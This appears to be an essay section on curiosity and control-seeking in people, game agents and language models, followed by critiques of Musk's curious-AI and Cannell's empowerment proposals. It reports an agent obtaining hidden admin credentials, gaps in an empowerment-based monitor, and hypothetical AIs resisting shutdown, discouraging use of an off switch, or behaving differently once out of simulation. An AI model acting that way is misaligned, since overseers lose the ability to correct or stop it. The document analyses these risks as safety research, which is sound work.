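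The game also lacks most of what makes control a safety problem. Ingredients never run out, making a new element never makes an old one unavailable, and nobody else needs the player's inventory. Because players can gain options without taking them from others, the study can't show whether people who like having options would do so.

In *Tiny Pixels*, scrambling the names removed the effect of empowerment, but it probably didn't change what the players wanted. They couldn't tell which elements would be fruitful. A weight near zero on empowerment can therefore mean either that someone doesn't care about options or that they can't recognise them, which matters for interpreting the language-model results below.

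### Adults, children and agents in the same world

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared people with trained agents in *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft* in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without seeing a score or being told what to aim for. The researchers measured their progress by the share of the game's achievements they unlocked and how much of the map they visited.

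They then calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy was the variety of situations the player had been in. Information gain was a count-based substitute that gave a player credit for trying an action in a given situation, and less credit for each repetition. Empowerment was a one-step channel capacity, calculated from the effects the player had seen and added up over all situations.

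Both entropy and empowerment rose with the achievement scores, but information gain didn't. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can score high on information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Children scored as high as adults on information gain, but adults did better on nearly all the progress scores. Over time, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues infer that variety may be a more useful guide early in exploration, and control later.

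However, the empowerment figures partly measure knowledge. The researchers assumed that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any outcome, so it adds little empowerment to a player's total. The total rises as the player tries more actions and sees what they do, as it did for the agent with the four-button console. Someone who has made more tools has also seen more effects, so some correlation with achievement follows from this calculation.

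Their measure of information gain has the opposite problem. The first try of an action adds 1 bit and the second adds 0.58, whatever happens. A player who keeps hitting the same rock with bare hands still earns a little credit long after learning that it won't break, whereas an exact learner would get none. So this measure's failure to track progress is weak evidence that people don't seek information. Lidayan and colleagues cite other studies in which people seemed to seek information gain, and some in which people preferred tasks where they expected to improve fastest.

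### Language models in the combining game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave *Little Alchemy 2* to five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek-R1. At each turn, the model received the rules, its inventory and a record of its earlier attempts, and had to name two elements. The researchers used the same human data and the same two kinds of score as Brändle and colleagues, but adjusted the empowerment values up or down after each success or failure.

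The o1 model found more elements than people, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o and the Llama models did worse than people, and their choices depended mainly on uncertainty, while people balanced uncertainty with empowerment.

With more randomness in their answers, the models repeated fewer failed combinations, but most of the new combinations they tried also failed. Prompting GPT-4o to think further ahead, avoid repetition and look for more creative combinations didn't help significantly, and the model still found only 43 elements on average.

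DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests what a better search looks like. On its 200th turn, with 48 elements found, the model reviewed its failures, noted that two villages had made a city, and considered several pairs it had already tried. It then chose city and water because they might make a port or a harbour. The combination failed, but the guess was based on the meanings of the words, which the uncertainty score does not take into account.

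Pan and colleagues also looked inside the larger Llama model. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and they searched each layer for features that correlated with the two scores and with the model's choice. The correlation with choice peaked in layer 1, with uncertainty in layer 2, and with empowerment only in layer 72. They conclude that the model chooses before it has considered empowerment, which their title calls "thinking too fast". But the model runs through all its layers before it outputs a word, so a late feature can still affect the answer. The correlation with empowerment may also peak late because judging what an element could lead to takes more processing than counting how often it appears in the record. The researchers say the underlying cause is still unclear.

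The Llama models' low weight on empowerment could reflect a lack of ability, as with the players of *Tiny Pixels*. The models may have been unable to predict which elements were fruitful, whatever their training led them to prefer. If so, more capable models should rely on empowerment more, as people do when they understand the words.

These five models are well behind the frontier, and no study appears to have repeated the comparison of the two drives with models from 2026. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a related game, *GemForge*, in which players discover recipes in several tiers while managing scarce ingredients. Claude Opus 5 reached an average best score of 93.9 within five attempts, against 99.9 for the top human player. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 61.8, with large differences between runs. Some current models can therefore do very well at discovering recipes, but the scores don't show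 whether they chose combinations for what they would learn or for what they could make next.

### Estimating control from transcripts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured control without comparing it with curiosity. They studied language models that act over many steps, for example by browsing websites, and estimated their effective empowerment from records of what the models saw and did. The estimate measures how much knowing an agent's action helps predict what the agent will see later.

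1. A network turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
2. The network learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of unrelated ones, using only the agent's current observation.
3. It learns to do the same using the current observation and the action together.
4. The average difference between the two resulting scores is the estimated empowerment.

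If an action made a page eight times as likely to appear later as it usually was from that point, that page would contribute log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to the average. The simpler method of counting identical observations fails with ordinary language, because it would treat "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at 2,1" as different places. In two text games where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, their estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

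The empowerment estimates often rose with task success. In a text version of a grid maze, removing the instruction to reason before acting cut the agents' empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and their performance fell too. On three of four test websites, the correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, although the comparison included only four models. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

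Two of their failures show that the measure can count actions that don't help with the task as control. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks on a copy of Reddit but had quite high empowerment. In 40 per cent of its runs, it left the test site for real websites, where it could reach many different pages unrelated to the task. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid commands and got various error messages. Because each message depended on what the model had typed, the estimate counted this as influence. The error messages resemble Csaky's settable distractor, which an agent can control without affecting anything useful.

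### The actions that raised it

Song and colleagues also tested whether a jump in empowerment could reveal that an agent was gaining more access than its operators intended. They changed the administration pages of a test shop so that the agent started logged out. It had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them before it could do its assigned tasks. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step did this in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both failed.

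Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the gap of 0.36 bits was statistically significant. Most of the evidence came from the password. The difference for usernames alone wasn't statistically significant, which makes sense because a correct username is useless with the wrong password.

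The agent received no reward for logging in. It looked for the password because the task required it, so both information and control were means to an end. Someone who saw only these steps might wrongly conclude that the agent was curious about hidden pages or wanted administrator rights.

A monitor using this measure could flag a successful login without a list of forbidden actions. But the measure only covers influence that the agent exercises, so the monitor would detect little if an agent had found the password and was waiting to use it. Song and colleagues note that the measure also misses indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe. The monitor could therefore overlook an agent that persuaded an employee to log in on its behalf.

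### Similar behaviour from different rewards

The trained agents in *Crafter* show how hard it is to infer a reward from behaviour, because the researchers knew what each agent's reward was. NovelD earned reward for novelty, in a form inspired by information gain. It gained more empowerment than the children, and about as much as an agent trained on the game's achievements, although it was not rewarded for control. Another agent, APT, earned reward for reaching varied states, but scored lower on variety than both NovelD and the achievement-trained agent. Lidayan and colleagues call this surprising. It may have happened because they measured variety with a simplified description of the game that left out movement.

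Control-seeking can also be mistaken for curiosity. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) tested two agents, one with a reward inspired by empowerment and one with a reward inspired by information gain. It found some evidence that the empowerment agent also explored, presumably because control depends on knowing what one's actions do. For the same reason, *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tried rewarding agents for information gain and empowerment together.

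A person or model may gather options for their own sake, for the knowledge they lead to, or to succeed at some task. Language models learn from text written by people, so they may also be imitating human preferences when they play a game. Observations like these can show that a system recognises and gains control without a reward for it, but they can't show what the same system would do after long training on a knowledge-seeking or control-seeking reward. People who like fruitful elements stop playing after an hour or an evening, while training keeps strengthening whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including ways of exploiting faults that no player would have the patience to try.

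A better test would make the drives conflict. Suppose each attempt in a game like *GemForge* used up its ingredients. A player has one rare gem with eight known uses and one untested use that has an even chance of working. As with the sealed machine, a knowledge-seeker would try the untested use and a control-seeker would keep the gem. A player who only wanted a high score would use it in the most valuable known recipe.

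## Argument: would a very capable curious or control-seeking AI be benign?

The agents and models in these studies could do little damage outside a game or a test website. Claims about far more capable systems rest mostly on argument. Two proposals have drawn detailed replies. Elon Musk says that a very curious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would want humanity to survive. Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and neuroscience, wants AI to maximise humanity's empowerment. He agrees with his critics that an AI seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous.

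### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk made his claim on 12 July 2023, the day he launched his AI company, xAI. According to NBC San Diego, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but since that didn't seem realistic, he would try to "grow an AI in a good way". He said this AI would be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", and that it would be "pro-humanity" because it wanted to understand the universe. His reason, quoted in *Fortune* (2023), was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

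Milmo (2023) reported in *Musk startup aims to develop 'pro-humanity, maximally curious' AI* that Musk intended curiosity to replace programmed moral guidelines. Musk objected that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. He also worried that an AI trained to follow a moral code could switch to pursuing the opposite.

In July 2025, around the release of xAI's model Grok 4, Musk said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity. He would want to live to see the outcome even if it turned out badly, as Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported. He gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2026, in an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*:

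1. An AI has to be curious and has to exist in order to understand the universe, so an AI with this mission would want intelligence to survive and spread.
2. A curious AI would want to know how humanity will develop, so it would want humanity to continue.
3. Destroying humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from people.

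Musk called these probabilities, not certainties. He also said people won't stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees expand their territory. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them.

The third step has some formal support. An ideal information-seeking agent that doesn't discount the future puts off destroying a source of information until it has learned what it can from that source. Musk is also right that people use few of the available resources, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But the formal result applies only while the source remains informative, and it doesn't guarantee the welfare of the people who provide the information. People could also survive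 but lose control over their future, like chimpanzees in a reserve whose boundaries humans set.

### Interest without care

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), replied that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also get bored. Alexander writes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

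Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people, since an AI could dissect a few thousand of them, work out the general principles and run simulations from then on. A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose the AI starts with no idea what proportion of people would behave in a certain way. Once it has observed a large sample, each doubling of the sample adds only about half a bit of information about that proportion, so in a population of eight billion, observing the last four billion people would add about half a bit in total.

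Facts about particular people don't run out so quickly, because every life is different. An AI rewarded for learning such facts would have a reason to keep watching people, but it could also get new facts by shuffling a pack of cards and reading the order. Musk's argument requires an AI that stays interested in people's lives but not in shuffled cards. A reward for learning general laws wouldn't encourage shuffling, but it would fade as the AI came to understand people. Rewarding any new fact would avoid that problem, but it would also reward shuffling cards.

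Even an AI with a lasting interest in people might not be benign. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, argues that Musk makes the wrong comparison when he says people are more interesting than rocks, because an AI that maximises interest would compare people with everything else it could make from the same resources. Patel had raised this objection in the interview, and Musk answered that many copies of the same robot wouldn't be very interesting. Mowshowitz replies that the AI could make the robots different from one another.

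Patel suggested that the AI might leave people on Earth while a million kinds of robot settled other star systems. This is the most favourable version of Musk's argument, because the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth. It still depends on an intuition that the AI would learn more from free people than from captive people, simulated people or some other use of the planet.

### Which kind of curiosity?

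Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI whenever it acted curious, and the AI went off to find lost cities and send probes to distant moons. Several different goals would explain this behaviour, and they could lead to very different results once the AI was powerful:

- If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it might empty the solar system to be certain of the answer.
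- If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, who would make the world more complicated.
- If it valued complexity in the mathematical sense, it might replace people with random noise.

An exact reward for information gain avoids the first and third outcomes. The information-seeking agent doesn't jump into a pit to make its predictions perfect, and it loses interest in noise once it recognises it as such. The same result is also a reply to Mowshowitz's remark that the easiest way to know where humanity will go is to make sure the answer is "nowhere", because an AI that ended humanity would know the answer but would have learned very little. However, these results concern ideal agents. In experiments, agents with approximate rewards still got stuck on noise.

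Information gain doesn't settle the second case, because a designer still has to choose which facts count. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that human curiosity is selective. For example, most people would rather hear gossip than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. To give an AI this kind of curiosity, developers would have to reconcile different people's interests, turn them into a training objective and check that the AI had adopted it. According to the post, this would be as hard as giving an AI human values. The post also argues that people seem more curious about conflict than harmony, so an AI with human curiosity might preserve poverty and disease to see how people cope.

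A neutral measure of curiosity, such as information gain, is easier to define than human-like curiosity, but an AI rewarded for it would not treat people as especially important. An AI with human-like curiosity might, but its developers would have to choose whose preferences to program, which Musk wanted his proposal to avoid.

### Truth-seeking is a different trait

Musk usually mentions curiosity and truth-seeking together, but curiosity affects which questions an AI pursues, and truth-seeking affects whether its beliefs fit the evidence. An AI with both traits can still lie to people.

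In the 2026 interview, Musk argued that a deluded AI can't understand the universe, and that a rocket with a design error will blow up. The theory of the delusion box supports the first point, since an ideal information-seeker can't expect to learn more about the world by falsifying its observations. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so accurate beliefs about physics don't guarantee good aims. He also pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had built.

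Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", and that people already fool one another all the time. He wants to train future AI by testing its technologies against the laws of physics. This would reward the AI for completing tasks rather than for curiosity, and it could earn the reward with a working weapon as easily as with a working rocket. He also wants tools that trace errors and attempts at deception inside the model, which address Patel's concern more directly.

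Musk's attempts to get truthful answers from Grok have also gone wrong. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The incident shows how hard it is to steer a chatbot with written instructions, but it is little evidence of how a very curious agent would treat people.

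Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be deadly, because happy, healthy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. Like Alexander's objection, their argument assumes that the AI would find a better use for the resources people need. That is plausible for a maximiser, but nobody has proved it.

### Cannell's case for empowering humanity

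Cannell starts from the idea that almost every long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. People want different things, and their values change, but more options would help nearly everyone. An AI could therefore maximise people's empowerment and let them decide what to do with it, without needing a detailed model of human values.

Cannell thinks a capable AI would need most of the machinery for this anyway. It would predict possible futures, find itself in them and estimate how much control it would have. An AI built to help would do the same calculation for people. He would measure people's influence over the state of the world, because if the measure were based on sensor readings, even a mirror could appear to give a lot of control.

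Turner and colleagues' theorems support the claim that, under certain conditions, options are useful for most goals. Cannell goes further and claims that, with a long enough planning period, maximising someone's empowerment today is equivalent to maximising their ability to achieve their long-term values, whatever those are. The theorems don't establish this, and in some cases most goals favour an action that leads to less power. The theorems also concern an agent's own options, so extending them to an AI that manages other people's options relies on intuition.

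### Options that nobody uses

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that people want power mainly as a means to things such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that valued only people's power would have a reason to stop them from using it for those things. Suppose someone's savings let them reach 1,024 different futures, or 10 bits of empowerment, and a holiday would reduce this to 512, or 9 bits. The AI would count the holiday as a loss of 1 bit and give no credit for the enjoyment. It would object for the same reason every year, so it would never favor spending the money.

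Cannell says empowerment is almost, but not quite, enough, because it covers only the long-term part of what people value. He would add a learned model of their short-term wishes. He also suggests that the AI could maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, and then not care how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem, but he suspects that if the learned model were good enough, the empowerment term would become unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power whenever that helped.

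An experiment shows a mild form of the problem. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in *Lunar Lander*, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have reduced the player's options. Cannell replies that the game is too short for his argument to apply, and that in a longer game with limited fuel, landing safely would preserve more options. His reply is reasonable for the game, but people often want to finish things even when finishing leaves them with fewer options, however far ahead the AI plans.

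Other critics give the examples of a protester who chains herself to a tree and a person who wants to die. Cannell thinks a well-designed AI should prevent suicide, since most people who want to die would prefer an end to their suffering if they believed it was possible. That doesn't settle the case of a terminally ill patient who chooses assisted dying where it is legal. An AI that maximised only the patient's empowerment would oppose the choice even if the doctors supported it.

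### People who are easier to empower

Byrnes also worries that the AI would change what people want. For example, a system of automatically enforced contracts might coordinate people better than trust does. The AI might then remove people's capacity for trust and friendship, leaving them more powerful, although most people would consider this a terrible loss. If it copied human minds into computers, it could leave out every desire except the desire for power.

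Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could create wealth for people more easily than it could turn them into better wealth creators, and that it would have to preserve their identity for their empowerment to mean anything. A critic answers that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change people as much as the designer's test of identity allowed. A strict test would limit the damage, but someone would have to write it, and Cannell's proposal was meant to avoid specifying in detail what people value.

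The incentive to change people also depends on how the designer measures control. Empowerment in its original sense assumes the best possible choice of actions, so a person's tastes don't directly affect it, but they do affect effective empowerment. A vegetarian who always chooses the same one of four meals has zero effective empowerment over that choice, while someone who picks at random has 2 bits. An AI that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have a reason to weaken the vegetarian's convictions. This example is an inference from the definition, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

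Another critic imagines a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous control but no way to choose a good outcome. The switch board that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe has the same fault on a smaller scale.

### The two proposals side by side

The entries for the curious AI assume a reward for information gain, which is more favourable to Musk's argument than prediction error.

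| Question | Curious AI | AI that empowers people |
|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge or control counts? | The AI's own knowledge | The control of the people its designer includes |
| Can the goal be satisfied? | Yes, if the facts that count are fixed and limited | Not without a limit such as an end date |
| What happens to people who resist? | The AI can study them, or stop them if they interfere with its learning | They may gain power over the AI, but it opposes choices that reduce their options |
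| How costly is a small error? | The AI may prefer noise, or ignore the facts that make people worth keeping | The AI may leave people out, or give them useless control |
| Which part has formal support? | Ideal information-seekers gain nothing by falsifying observations and avoid traps that end their learning | More options are useful for many goals, under certain conditions |
| Which part rests on intuition? | Free people would teach the AI more than any replacement | Maximising people's options would serve what they value |

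If a curious AI learned everything that counted toward its goal, it would no longer have a reason to experiment on people, but it would have no reason to protect them either. Before then, it would have a reason to resist shutdown, which would end its learning. Alexander sees this loss of control as a reason to build AI that follows orders instead. Musk could tell an obedient AI to try being curious and order it to stop if it began to hurt people, but he couldn't take back a goal of maximal curiosity.

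Cannell argues that his AI would want people to have power over it, because that would be part of their empowerment. This gives it some reason to provide an off switch, but less reason to let anyone use it. Suppose people have 10 bits of empowerment with the AI's help and would have 6 without it. The switch gives them another option, but pressing it lowers their empowerment by 4 bits at every later step. The AI would therefore want people to have the switch, but would try to dissuade or prevent them from pressing it.

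It would also be hard to tell whether an AI had the goal Cannell intended. He concedes that an AI seeking power for humanity and one seeking it for itself would look alike at first, since both would gather knowledge and resources. To tell them apart, he would test AIs in simulated worlds and examine their internal workings. Byrnes supports testing in simulations but warns that an AI could behave well there but differently in reality, especially if it had no concept of a computer until it left the simulation.

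A detail in how either proposal is defined could lead an AI to stop people from having children. Alexander's example is an AI that is curious only about things that already exist. Cannell notes that an AI empowering a narrow group of people might have an incentive to end reproduction, because children would use resources that the group could keep. Including future generations in the group would remove this incentive, but the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. Yang and colleagues' experiments with bystanders suggest that leaving people out can harm them even when the AI has no reason to do so.

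Cannell is encouraged that the helpful AI and the selfish one would share nearly all of their design and differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise. But this also makes an error about whom to empower especially dangerous. If the AI identified itself as the one to empower, it would become the control-seeker that both Cannell and his critics fear, even if everything else worked as intended.
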